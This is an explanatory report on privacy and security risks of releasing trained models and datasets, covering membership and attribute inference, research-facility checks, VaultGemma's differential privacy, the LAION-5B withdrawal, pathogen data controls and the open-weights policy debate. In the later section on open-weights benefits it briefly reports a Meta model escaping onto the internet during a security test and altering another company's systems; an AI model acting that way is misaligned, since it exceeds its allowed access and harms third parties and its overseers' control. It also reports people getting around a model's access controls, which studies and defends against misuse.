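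A model has memorised a piece of training material if it can reproduce it. Nobody could find a memorised paragraph by reading the weights, but someone who types the paragraph's opening words may get the rest, including any name or address in it. Some simpler models store training records directly. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* (Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues) gives the example of support vector machines, a common type of classifier that keeps some of its training records because it needs them to make predictions.

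Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. A model tends to fit the records it was trained on slightly better than new ones, so an unusually confident prediction about someone is a clue that the developer used their record. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) gives the example of a model that predicts the outcome of cancer treatment. Its training data includes only cancer patients, so anyone who establishes that a famous person's record was used learns that the person had cancer.

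An attacker who has part of a record can also use a model to infer the rest. In another of DARE UK's examples, the attacker knows that a Member of Parliament is 62, smokes, and has diabetes and asthma. By querying a model trained on local hospital data, the attacker finds that the MP is very likely overweight with slightly high blood pressure. This is attribute disclosure, as in the table that revealed Anna's illness.

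It is unclear how often such attacks would work in practice. DARE UK's researchers found no example of a real data breach from a trained model. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) argues that these attacks are unlikely to reveal anything sensitive. To do so, the training data would have to cover everyone in the relevant group, and those who match the attacker's description would have to share the same sensitive value. Otherwise the target could plausibly deny what the attacker infers. The review also found that attacks using a reasonable amount of computing are unreliable against accurate models that don't fit their training data too closely.

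This is somewhat reassuring about a hospital's classifier. But the review left language models to future work, noting that researchers have already shown that these models memorise and leak training data.

### How UK research facilities check a model

Trusted research environments are secure facilities where approved researchers analyse confidential records, such as medical histories with the names removed. Staff check every result before it leaves. They usually require each figure in a table to represent a minimum number of people, most often five or ten, according to *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023). They pass most regression results with little scrutiny, because the coefficients summarise many people.

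Ritchie and colleagues explain why staff cannot treat a machine-learning model as a very large regression, although it looks like one. The model may have millions of parameters in a file that no person can read. The file may include training records, by accident or because a researcher hid them there. A model that sorts people into groups may also contain a great many small groups whose members all share a characteristic, and nobody has settled whether any one of these groups matters. Researchers interviewed staff at 14 UK facilities and six abroad and found that none of the facilities had a mature process for checking models.

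The GRAIMATTER project, which produced DARE UK's recommendations, proposed that a facility either examine a model closely enough to release it or keep it behind a service that limits who can send queries and how many. Only the first option is possible for open weights. The project also recommended that facilities withhold some data from the researchers, so that staff can compare how the model behaves on its training records and on similar records not used in training.

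A later project, SACRO, developed software for these checks. Smith, Preen and colleagues (2022), in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments*, describe how it works. Before training, it warns researchers about risky settings. For example, the usual default for a decision tree, which sorts people into groups, allows a group of one person, the equivalent of a lone 1 in a census table. After training, it runs three main attacks:

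- A standard membership test estimates how well an outsider could tell which records the developer used.
- A worst-case membership test gives the simulated attacker the true list of training records to learn from. It is meant to set an upper limit on what future attacks could achieve.
- An attribute test removes one detail from each record and measures how often the model lets an attacker restore it.

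If an attacker in the attribute test can correctly restore smoking status for 12% of the training records and 8% of the records held back, the ratio is 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. The software treats any ratio above 1 as a leak. If both figures were 12%, the model would pass, because it would reveal only a general pattern that applies equally to people outside the data. The Census Bureau's researchers reasoned the same way when they declined to count a correct guess about a Lincoln County resident's race as a breach.

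A limit of 1 is too strict to apply automatically, because chance alone would push the ratio above 1 for about half of harmless models. Smith and colleagues intend the figure to start a discussion between staff and researchers, partly because some details are more sensitive than others. Each facility records its other limits in a settings file that researchers cannot change.

These limits don't rest on an agreed standard. Ritchie and colleagues report that computer scientists tend to ask how often an attacker would be right, while statisticians don't want anyone even to believe they have identified someone. ONS had the same difficulty in 2021, when its intruders were confident about tables they knew contained errors.

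Responsibility for the decision is clearer than it was for gpt-oss. Governance and ethics committees approve the project and the facility's staff test the model, so the researchers who want the model released do not judge whether it is safe. DARE UK also recommended that the organisation legally responsible for the data approve the testing process. Staff at the University of Dundee's facility attack each model with full access to its parameters, according to HIC Services' *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) assigns each of its 28 recommendations to a specific role. It also proposes sorting projects into tiers by the likelihood of an attack and the severity of a possible leak, so that staff can spend the most effort on the riskiest models.

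A model that passes a leakage test may still leak training records. Brännvall and colleagues describe a membership test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. If staff test 1,000 training records, they should expect one flag even when nothing leaks, and two or more about a quarter of the time, so a second flag caused by a real leak would not stand out. Brännvall and colleagues therefore want testers to validate each method first on models with known leaks and to report how small a leak it can detect. OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning test has the same weakness.

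### When the law treats a model as anonymous

European regulators have set a standard for when a model counts as anonymous, but it has no numerical threshold. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. National regulators judge each claim of anonymity separately. If a model does not meet the standard, data protection law can apply to its weights.

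The likelihood that the weights reveal a person's record has to be insignificant for every person, and most tests cannot show this. They gain statistical power by combining thousands of records, so they may miss one patient with a very unusual history. Testers can report results separately for the most exposed records, but an estimate for a single person is often too uncertain to prove much.

Ritchie thinks demanding proof of safety is a mistake even for ordinary statistics, because someone can always imagine another attack. His guide advises staff to assume a result is safe, then look for a plausible chain of events that would expose someone. This approach works well for tables and regressions, which statisticians have studied for decades. It is riskier for open weights, because researchers are still discovering new attacks and the developer cannot withdraw the model when they do.

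The EDPB's 2026 draft anonymisation guidelines could change how the law treats models. Following a recent court ruling, they accept that the same data may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. This could help a research facility that sends a model to one hospital under strict conditions. It helps much less with open weights, because the developer has to consider what anyone might do with them. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) gives 30 October as the end of the public consultation.

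The other development is the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws. In October, the member states agreed a negotiating position that keeps the existing definition of personal data, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Opinion 28/2024 depends on that definition, so its test would still apply. The position would also make it easier to train AI on personal data. The privacy campaign group noyb objected in *AI* (2026) that it creates "massive loopholes". Negotiations with the European Parliament were still to come.

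The draft guidelines also suggest checking whether an inference depends on someone's data by comparing what can be learned with and without that person's records. Differential privacy limits this difference, even against future attacks, so it suits open weights well. But the guidelines don't mention it, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said how small ε would need to be.

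### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters, in 2025. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the beginning. Other developers have often added this protection only during fine-tuning, which leaves everything the model memorised earlier unprotected.

Google's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0, with δ, the small allowance for cases the ε limit does not cover, at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words of English. Noise enters during training, which repeats these steps 100,000 times:

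1. The software picks about 518,000 sequences at random.
2. For each sequence, it calculates how to change the weights so that the model would predict that text better.
3. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, which limits the influence of each sequence.
4. It adds the changes together, adds random noise, and adjusts the weights by the result.

The training data contained about 13 trillion tokens, so a typical sequence was used in only about four of the 100,000 steps. Noise from all the steps accumulates and hides the sequence's small contribution. A pattern that appears in millions of sequences, such as a rule of grammar, affects every step and stands out from this noise.

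Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma and earlier Gemma models for memorisation by prompting them with the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and comparing each continuation with the passage's next 50 tokens. They counted exact copies and near copies that differed by up to 10%. Every earlier Gemma model they checked had memorised some passages, but they detected no memorisation in VaultGemma.

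This result has a detection limit too. If the passages were representative, finding none in a million is compatible with a true rate of about three in a million, or about 38,000 of the roughly 12.7 billion training sequences. The test also looks only for copied wording, so it would miss a private fact that the model had learned to express differently. The mathematical guarantee covers both gaps, at least for a fact that appears in a single sequence.

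The protection made the model much less capable:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B (no differential privacy) | GPT-2 (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing how a passage continues | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues describe this as roughly what ordinary models could do five years earlier. Gemma 3 is a newer design, so some of the gap may come from its other improvements.

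In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found that VaultGemma also makes more false statements. They asked models to write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of those by Gemma 2, a model twice as large that Google trained on the same data mixture. The figure for GPT-2 was 39.1%, although OpenAI trained it before these Wikipedia articles existed. When VaultGemma had not learned a fact, it often made one up instead of leaving it out. That would be a serious drawback in medicine, where developers have good reason to want privacy.

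No stronger open model trained this way from the start seems to have appeared since. Ramesh and colleagues still used VaultGemma as their example in September 2026, by which time ordinary open models were far more capable.

### Why the guarantee does not cover shared knowledge

The privacy guarantees for VaultGemma (ε of 2) and the 2020 census (ε of 19.61) cover different things, so the lower ε doesn't by itself mean that VaultGemma protects a person more strictly. The census guarantee covers everything a person's record contributed to the redistricting tables, while VaultGemma's covers one sequence, and a person may appear in many. Google's software could split a long document across several sequences, and it sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately.

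Suppose two sequences contain the same fact. Removing one can change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing both can change it by up to e^ε × e^ε = e^(2ε). For k sequences the maximum factor is e^(kε), so the exponent grows in proportion to the number of sequences.

The allowance δ grows even faster, because each further sequence multiplies the earlier allowance by e^ε and adds another δ:

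δ for k sequences = δ × (1 + e^ε + e^(2ε) + … + e^((k−1)ε))

For VaultGemma, this gives:

| Sequences containing the fact | Limit on ε | Highest belief after starting at 50%, ignoring δ | Allowance δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 1 in 9 billion |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% | 1 in 144 million |
| 7 | 14 | 99.9999% | 1 in 48,000 |
| 12 | 24 | Almost 100% | About 1 in 2 |
| 13 | 26 | No limit | More than 1 |

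At 13 sequences, this guarantee no longer rules anything out, because no probability can exceed 1. If 100 documents in separate sequences contain the fact, the limit on ε is 200, which would allow the fact to make a result about 7 × 10⁸⁶ times more likely. A more exact calculation based on the noise could give smaller figures, but they would still grow with each repetition.

Differential privacy gives somebody whose address appears on 20 websites much less protection than somebody whose address appears on one. The problem is more basic for hazardous content. Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many records have in common, because that knowledge doesn't depend on any one record. It therefore lets a model learn a dangerous laboratory method that hundreds of papers describe.

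Even when the privacy limit for a fact is meaningless, the model may not have learned that fact. Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, going through the data 15 times. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in total. These thresholds don't transfer directly to VaultGemma, which trained on far more text and answered some trivia questions at ε = 2. But they suggest that noise added for privacy could also prevent a model from learning some hazardous facts.

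Differentially private training would be a poor way to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, because the noise it adds affects harmless facts just as much as dangerous ones of the same rarity. The *Deep Ignorance* filter removed most of the knowledge it targeted with almost no loss on general tests, while VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy, scored less than a third as high as Gemma 3 on trivia.

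Fine-tuning cannot weaken VaultGemma's privacy guarantee for its original training data, because nothing an attacker does to the weights can restore information about a record that the noise has hidden. But fine-tuning on published papers can still teach the model a laboratory method it lacks, as it can with a filtered model.

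## Datasets with hazardous content: LAION-5B and pathogen data

Teaching a model what was filtered out of its training data requires suitable data, so dataset publishers also affect how dangerous open models can become. A dataset can also do harm directly. LAION-5B, a public index of images on the web, included links to images of child sexual abuse, and its publisher withdrew it. Biologists are now debating whether to restrict some data on viruses before laboratories produce much more of it.

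### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION, a German nonprofit that builds free datasets for AI research, assembled LAION-5B in 2022. The dataset is an index of more than 5.85 billion entries, each pairing a link to an image with some text about it. LAION (2023) emphasised that it had published only links, taken from a public archive of the web, and no images. Anyone training a model on the dataset had to download the images separately, as the developers of the image generator Stable Diffusion did.

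LAION had filtered the links for illegal material before publishing them, but Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported that some links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM) had got through. *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, a summary by his research group, the Stanford Internet Observatory, refers to hundreds of known CSAM images. According to LAION (2024), Thiel confirmed 1,008 working links to CSAM or likely CSAM, about one in 5.8 million entries.

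LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, the day the report came out, and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from the press only a day earlier, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Security researchers normally warn the affected organisation first. LAION's complaint seems fair, because the announcement told everyone that a public file led to abuse images. Anyone who already had the file could then look for them.

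### What "clean" meant

LAION identified the links to remove by comparing hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct a picture from its hash. Child protection organisations keep lists of hashes for abuse images they have identified. LAION had computed hashes for its own images in early 2023 to guard against tampering, so it could compare them with these lists without opening a link or looking at a picture.

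LAION received more than 16 million hashes from the UK's Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and about 3,000 more from Thiel.

| Source of the hashes | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Total without duplicates | 2,236 |

In August 2024 LAION published a revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, which it called "thoroughly cleaned of known links to suspected CSAM". Known links were those that matched its partners' lists as of July 2024. LAION removed all of them, but it could not check for images that nobody had listed. The kind of hash it used also misses a listed image if someone has changed the file.

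LAION describes 2,236 as an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead. It also says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands. But the figure is an upper bound only for links to images on the lists, and the lists were clearly incomplete. The Canadian list missed 1,107 of the 2,236 links, and Thiel's missed 522.

Census offices use the overlap between two counts to estimate how many people both missed. About 620 links were on both the Canadian list and Thiel's, so the same method gives a total of 1,129 × 1,714 ÷ 620 ≈ 3,100 links, nearly 900 more than LAION found. This estimate is probably too low, because the method assumes that the two lists are independent and Thiel had used information from the Canadian centre. Though very rough, it is a better guide to the residual risk than the number of matches taken as a maximum.

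Possessing such images is a crime in most countries, so LAION could not tolerate a few known links as ONS tolerated some correct guesses by its intruders. It accepted the risk that the dataset might still link to images nobody had listed. To reduce that risk, it also removed about 65 million links that an automatic score and a keyword list flagged as suspicious. A stricter version of the dataset leaves out about 176 million links, including most of the legal sexual content.

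Human Rights Watch reported that the original dataset also contained 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of the links, but removed every one that matched the group's list.

### Old copies and trained models

LAION could not delete other people's copies of LAION-5B, so it gave them a voluntary way to clean their own: they can compare their copy with Re-LAION-5B and delete every link missing from the new version. The same comparison could have exposed the illegal links, since the missing links include every illegal one LAION found. But LAION removed so many other links at the same time that only about one in 29,000 of the missing links had matched a hash of known illegal material.

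Cleaning the dataset also did not change models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers retire these models and stop distributing them "where feasible". About eight months after the report, the company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

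Thiel argued that such a dataset should have been "confined to a research operation, if anything". LAION replied that openness is safer because outsiders can find and report problems, which they can't do when companies keep their training data secret. Thiel's work supports LAION's argument, since he could examine the dataset only because it was available. But LAION could have given access to approved researchers, including Thiel, without giving it to everyone else.

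LAION has moved a little towards Thiel's position. People who want Re-LAION-5B must now state their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading it. However, the dataset's licence lets them pass it on, so these conditions have little effect after the first download. Checking the hashes before publication would be more useful. LAION now recommends this to anyone who builds a dataset from the web, because it concluded that filters alone are not reliable enough.

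### Sorting pathogen data into levels

Nobody has a list of hazardous biological data to check a dataset against. Whether a dataset is dangerous depends on what a model could learn from it, and much hazardous data is also useful for making vaccines. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) proposed sorting data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with stricter access at each higher level. A related proposal appeared in *Science* in February 2026.

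| Level | Examples of data | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All biological data not covered below | Open |
| 1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with a record of use |
| 2 | Measurements of traits such as which species an animal virus can infect | Users must prove their identity |
| 3 | Measurements of traits such as how easily a human virus spreads or resists treatment | Approval for each use, in a secure system |
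| 4 | Data on variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better | Advance screening, in a secure system |

The virus genomes that Evo 2's developers left out would mostly belong in level 1, the restricted level with the mildest restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve the higher levels mainly for functional data, meaning laboratory measurements of what a virus does. They assume a model cannot easily predict a virus's behaviour from its genome alone, because cells and organisms are so complicated.

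That assumption may be wrong. The proposal cites models that predict from sequences alone how well viruses reproduce, and says that the levels would need revision if such models generalised well enough. In that case, some of the most important data would be in level 1, and much of it is already public.

The rules would apply only to new data because, as Axios notes, nobody can recall biological data once it is on the open web. Judd (2026) explains in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that existing US federal rules on the most dangerous pathogens cover physical possession of the organisms but not access to their genetic sequences, many of which are in public databases.

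### Who would decide?

Bloomfield and colleagues want the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules that scientists would use to classify their own data before collecting it. Local committees would review those classifications by a fixed deadline, and the Board itself would review the most worrying experiments. Scientists could appeal to a separate body.

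The proposal would not leave the decision to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, because a funder may not be objective about the risks of work it pays for. It would also cover private companies, which many existing US research rules do not. OpenAI, by contrast, both set the threshold for gpt-oss and judged whether the model had passed.

The definitions still need work. Bloomfield and colleagues base their levels on what data is "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn. They criticise earlier rules for using the same phrase, because scientists will disagree about whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. They want the Board to replace their own wording with objective rules that specify virus families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, two laboratories could put the same dataset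 in different levels.

The US government does not appear to have adopted the levels. In December 2025, Pannu (2025), a co-author of the proposal, asked Congress to have the White House science office develop a framework for controlling biological data. In June 2026, Senator Todd Young introduced a bill to create a single entry point to federal biological data, which Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act* (2026) describes as a way to speed up research while keeping existing privacy protections. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending its biosafety rules to all biohazards, but laboratory biosafety is a different problem from controlling data.

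After a conference in 2025, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on hazardous biological data, though not these particular access levels. Yassif, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, agrees that access should have several levels but calls it an open question whether the controls should extend beyond human pathogens.

### Objections to the levels

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) had already argued that nobody can identify in advance which data to remove to prevent dangerous predictions while leaving related useful ones intact. For example, a model that helps predict whether a virus will become more harmful may also help check that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. To prevent the dangerous predictions, a developer would have to exclude large amounts of data, which would probably hold back research.

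Supporters of the levels reply that very little data would be restricted. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Pannu, describes the aim as restricting only the most dangerous functional data, and Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data easily accessible. This answers the objection for biology as a whole, but not for virologists, who might find much of the data they need restricted. Vetted researchers would also keep access to the restricted data, whereas removing data from a model's training set takes the resulting abilities away from everyone who uses the model.

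Delay could do more damage than the restrictions. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by an academic at the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus binds to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the laboratory data might have been in level 3 or 4.

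Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would be, so a panel would have had to decide without good evidence. The Virginia academic, who otherwise praises the proposal, wants an exception that takes effect without a committee's approval. One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a new human virus appears and let the Board restore them later. This would leave dangerous data public if the outbreak turned out to be small, but waiting could do much more harm.

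The pandemic put similar pressure on privacy rules. *COVID-19* (2022), a study of barriers to sharing data, cites a proposal to lower the minimum population for an area to count as anonymous from 20,000 to between 50 and 100. A risk that is too high for routine statistics may be acceptable when people urgently need the data.

Researchers have reason to expect delays even without an emergency. NIH committees can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. The proposed deadlines and appeals are meant to address these problems, but meeting the deadlines would require enough qualified reviewers. Judd adds that a researcher studying microbes may already have to apply separately to ten or more databases. He suggests a single set of credentials for all of them, so a well-designed system could save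 some scientists time.

The remaining objection is that controlled access would favour rich institutions, because secure systems are expensive, especially if researchers need to train large models on them. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared platform, with user fees covering some running costs. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) adds that university promotion committees have only recently begun to reward scientists for publishing software and models openly, and that most would give little credit for a controlled release, which costs more to maintain.

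Scientists abroad could have the hardest time getting access. Young says his bill would protect US biological data from exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party, and NIH has already faced uncertainty over whether to share Americans' genetic data with foreign researchers. But a dangerous outbreak may begin in a country whose scientists have no approved institution to vouch for them. Bloomfield and colleagues hope other countries will adopt similar rules, since researchers could otherwise publish restricted data elsewhere.

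### How the UK grades access to census records

The UK census office has to make the same trade-off between protection and access, but it does not have to give everyone the same version of the data. It publishes tables for general use and releases records of individual people in several tiers. For the 2021 census of England and Wales, these are:

| Tier | Records | Detail | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
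| Public | 1% sample, about 600,000 people | About 20 variables, in broad categories | Anyone |
| Safeguarded | 5% samples, about 3 million people each | More variables and smaller areas | Registered users who accept a licence |
| Secure | Larger samples, up to full records | The most detail | Accredited researchers with an approved project, in a secure facility |

The public sample is safe partly because it is small. Suppose Anna, the older teacher from the village, is the only person in the country with her combination of characteristics. She has only a 1% chance of being in the file, but if someone finds a record that matches her exactly, it must be hers, so the office also uses broad categories. If 300 people in the country share Anna's characteristics as the file records them, any matching record has only a 1 in 300 chance of being hers.

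With full records, neither protection is available, so the office has to control how people use the data. It plans these controls with the Five Safes, a framework that ONS staff developed in the early 2000s. It asks whether the people, projects, data, settings and outputs are safe enough in combination, so stricter controls on some of them can make up for weaker controls on others. Bloomfield and colleagues propose using the same framework for pathogen data:

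| | Full census records | Hazardous pathogen data (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trained and accredited researchers | Vetted researchers whose institutions sign an agreement |
| Projects | Approved research that benefits the public | The same, with no unduly dangerous aims |
| Data | Names and addresses removed | Only what the project needs, as summaries where possible |
| Settings | A secure facility that the records cannot leave | Isolated computers that log every job |
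| Outputs | Staff check that results do not expose anyone | Staff also look for dangerous sequences and instructions |

When a file is public, the office can control only the data in it. LAION also relied almost entirely on filtering, and its new form adds only a weak check on people.

The Five Safes let researchers study sensitive records that would otherwise be unavailable, but the process is slow and inconvenient. A researcher has to qualify, get her project approved and wait for staff to check her results, and anyone who wants to verify her work has to do the same. Most users avoid this process because the public sample is enough for them, as it is for a student learning statistics.

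All of Us, an NIH programme with health data from more than 750,000 volunteers, has reduced some of the delay by approving researchers instead of individual requests. They must take training, pass an exam and have an institution accept responsibility for them. They can then start new studies without another review, as long as they describe each one publicly. By December 2024, 1,038 institutions had signed up, according to the National Academies. Scientists elsewhere could not join until their own institutions signed up.

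### Where pathogen data differs

Checking outputs works well for the census because researchers rarely want to publish anything about one person, but in virology the useful result may itself be hazardous. For example, a vaccine designer may need to know which mutations help a virus evade immunity, and averaging cannot make that information safe. Staff would have to judge what someone could do with each finding, which is much harder than checking whether a table contains a count of one.

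Vetting people is also less reliable when a government is behind the attempt. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, report that the AI company Anthropic disrupted five possible attempts to use its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Anthropic said that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely got around its access controls, and that it was difficult to tell what users intended. A state laboratory can put forward real scientists with real institutional affiliations, who may pass a check designed to exclude amateurs. Vetting could still stop many less capable attackers, and logs of each user's activity could help investigators afterwards.

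An AI model trained on hazardous data may also carry much of what makes the data hazardous. All of Us does not let researchers take any model out of its system, for fear of losing control of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the same ban to weights trained on highly hazardous data. UK facilities can release some models after testing them for leaks of personal records, but a model that leaks no personal records may still be very good at predicting how to make a virus more dangerous.

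### Can graded access work for weights?

A developer could give its weights only to vetted laboratories, much as the census office licenses its safeguarded samples. But a leaked census sample exposes some details about some people, while anyone who obtains the weights has the whole model and can alter it. Each additional laboratory is another place where the weights could leak.

If each laboratory independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10% with 20 laboratories and 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63% with 200. The developer can reduce the risk by approving fewer laboratories, but fewer people would then benefit from the model, and a single leak would still make it available to everyone.

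The secure tier is a better comparison. Researchers can use a model on the developer's servers, or fine-tune it inside a secure facility, without receiving the weights. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes an NTI framework for biological AI tools, according to which this can widen access as well as reduce risk, because the developer can monitor use and keep its safeguards in place. However, users lose the privacy and independence that open weights offer, and they cannot be sure that the model will remain available.

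The developer can also publish a less capable version for everyone, as the census office does with its 1% sample. Evo 2, whose training data left out some viruses, is roughly this kind of release. But someone with enough data on viruses can restore some of Evo 2's missing abilities, whereas nobody can rebuild the other 99% of census records from the sample. Controlling new pathogen data could therefore make open models safer, as Bloomfield and colleagues argue, because the data needed for retraining would be harder to find. These controls would help most with dangerous abilities that a model cannot learn from data already online.

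## The dispute over releasing the strongest open-weight models

US developers still largely decide for themselves how much risk to accept when publishing a model's weights. In 2026, companies, officials and researchers argued over whether the government should have a say. Much of the argument concerned marginal risk, the standard a US agency had proposed in 2024.

### The 2024 advice to monitor first

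The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the US president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in 2024. It counted a risk of open weights as marginal only if it met three conditions:

1. Publishing the weights creates more risk than keeping the same kind of model closed.
2. The risk is greater than that from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
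3. Future open models would add the risk to what people can already do with published weights.

Suppose a new open model can write persuasive scam emails. The risk fails the first condition if closed chatbots write them just as well, and the third if last year's open models do.

NTIA included the third condition because restrictions work best on models nobody has downloaded yet. It also warned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to release another.

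NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It advised the government to monitor each risk by choosing warning signs and setting a threshold for each sign, and to prepare possible responses, which could include banning the release of some weights.

This plan depends on what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining an ability and open models catching up. If closed models become dangerous at hacking, the government has that long to respond before anyone can download the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since measured the gap for hacking. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow tasks and one from November 2025 on longer tasks. The gap was therefore four to seven months, down from six to ten months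 for open models released in early and mid-2025, and few governments can write and enforce a new rule in four months.

NTIA also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they may not have proof that a model is too dangerous to release until after its release.

### The industry letter and Amodei's reply

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, an open model that came close to the best US models. Some US officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and others responded by signing Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. PPC Land reported 77 signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that they included Google and OpenAI.

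Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer from attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He wanted mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and spoke favourably of industry proposals that would exempt weaker ones.

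Both sides had money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips used to run open ones. Both opposed a ban on open weights, so they disagreed less than the accusations suggested. The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

The signatories and Amodei disagreed mainly about when the government should step in. The signatories wanted policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This would prevent officials from blocking useful models because of dangers that never materialise. But waiting for demonstrated harm suits products that the maker can recall, and thousands of people may already have an open-weight model when harm is first demonstrated. Amodei's approach of testing models before release avoids this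 problem, but such tests measure only what a model can do, so they could also block models that would have caused little harm.

### The benefits and the answers to them

The signatories argue that open weights give users access to strong models and control of their data, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and create competition that lowers prices for everyone. A joint investigation by two US House committees, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November, found demand for open models among American companies, which were adopting Chinese ones because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading systems.

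MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, accepts this case against a ban but argues that it doesn't justify exempting open-weight models from safety checks. His example is Muse Spark 1.1, a closed Meta model that got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta was planning to publish the weights of a later version. MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to test that version less strictly just because more people could get it.

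The reply is that compulsory testing also affects competition, because a month's delay hurts a small developer more than a large one, and a large company can more easily afford staff to deal with the government. Amodei's exemption for weaker models would reduce this problem, but not for a small company whose model is among the best.

The signatories argue that open weights help research and independent scrutiny in the same way as open-source software, which outsiders can inspect and improve. Thiel's discovery of the illegal links in LAION-5B supports this argument. The comparison is weaker once someone has found a flaw, because a software project can issue a fix that most users will install, but a developer cannot fix a copy of a model if its owner doesn't want it changed. Vetted outsiders could look for flaws before release, when the developer can still act on them, but fewer people would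 be looking and the developer would usually choose them.

The signatories also argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. Amodei replied that the advantage could just as well go to attackers, and that biology worried him most. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

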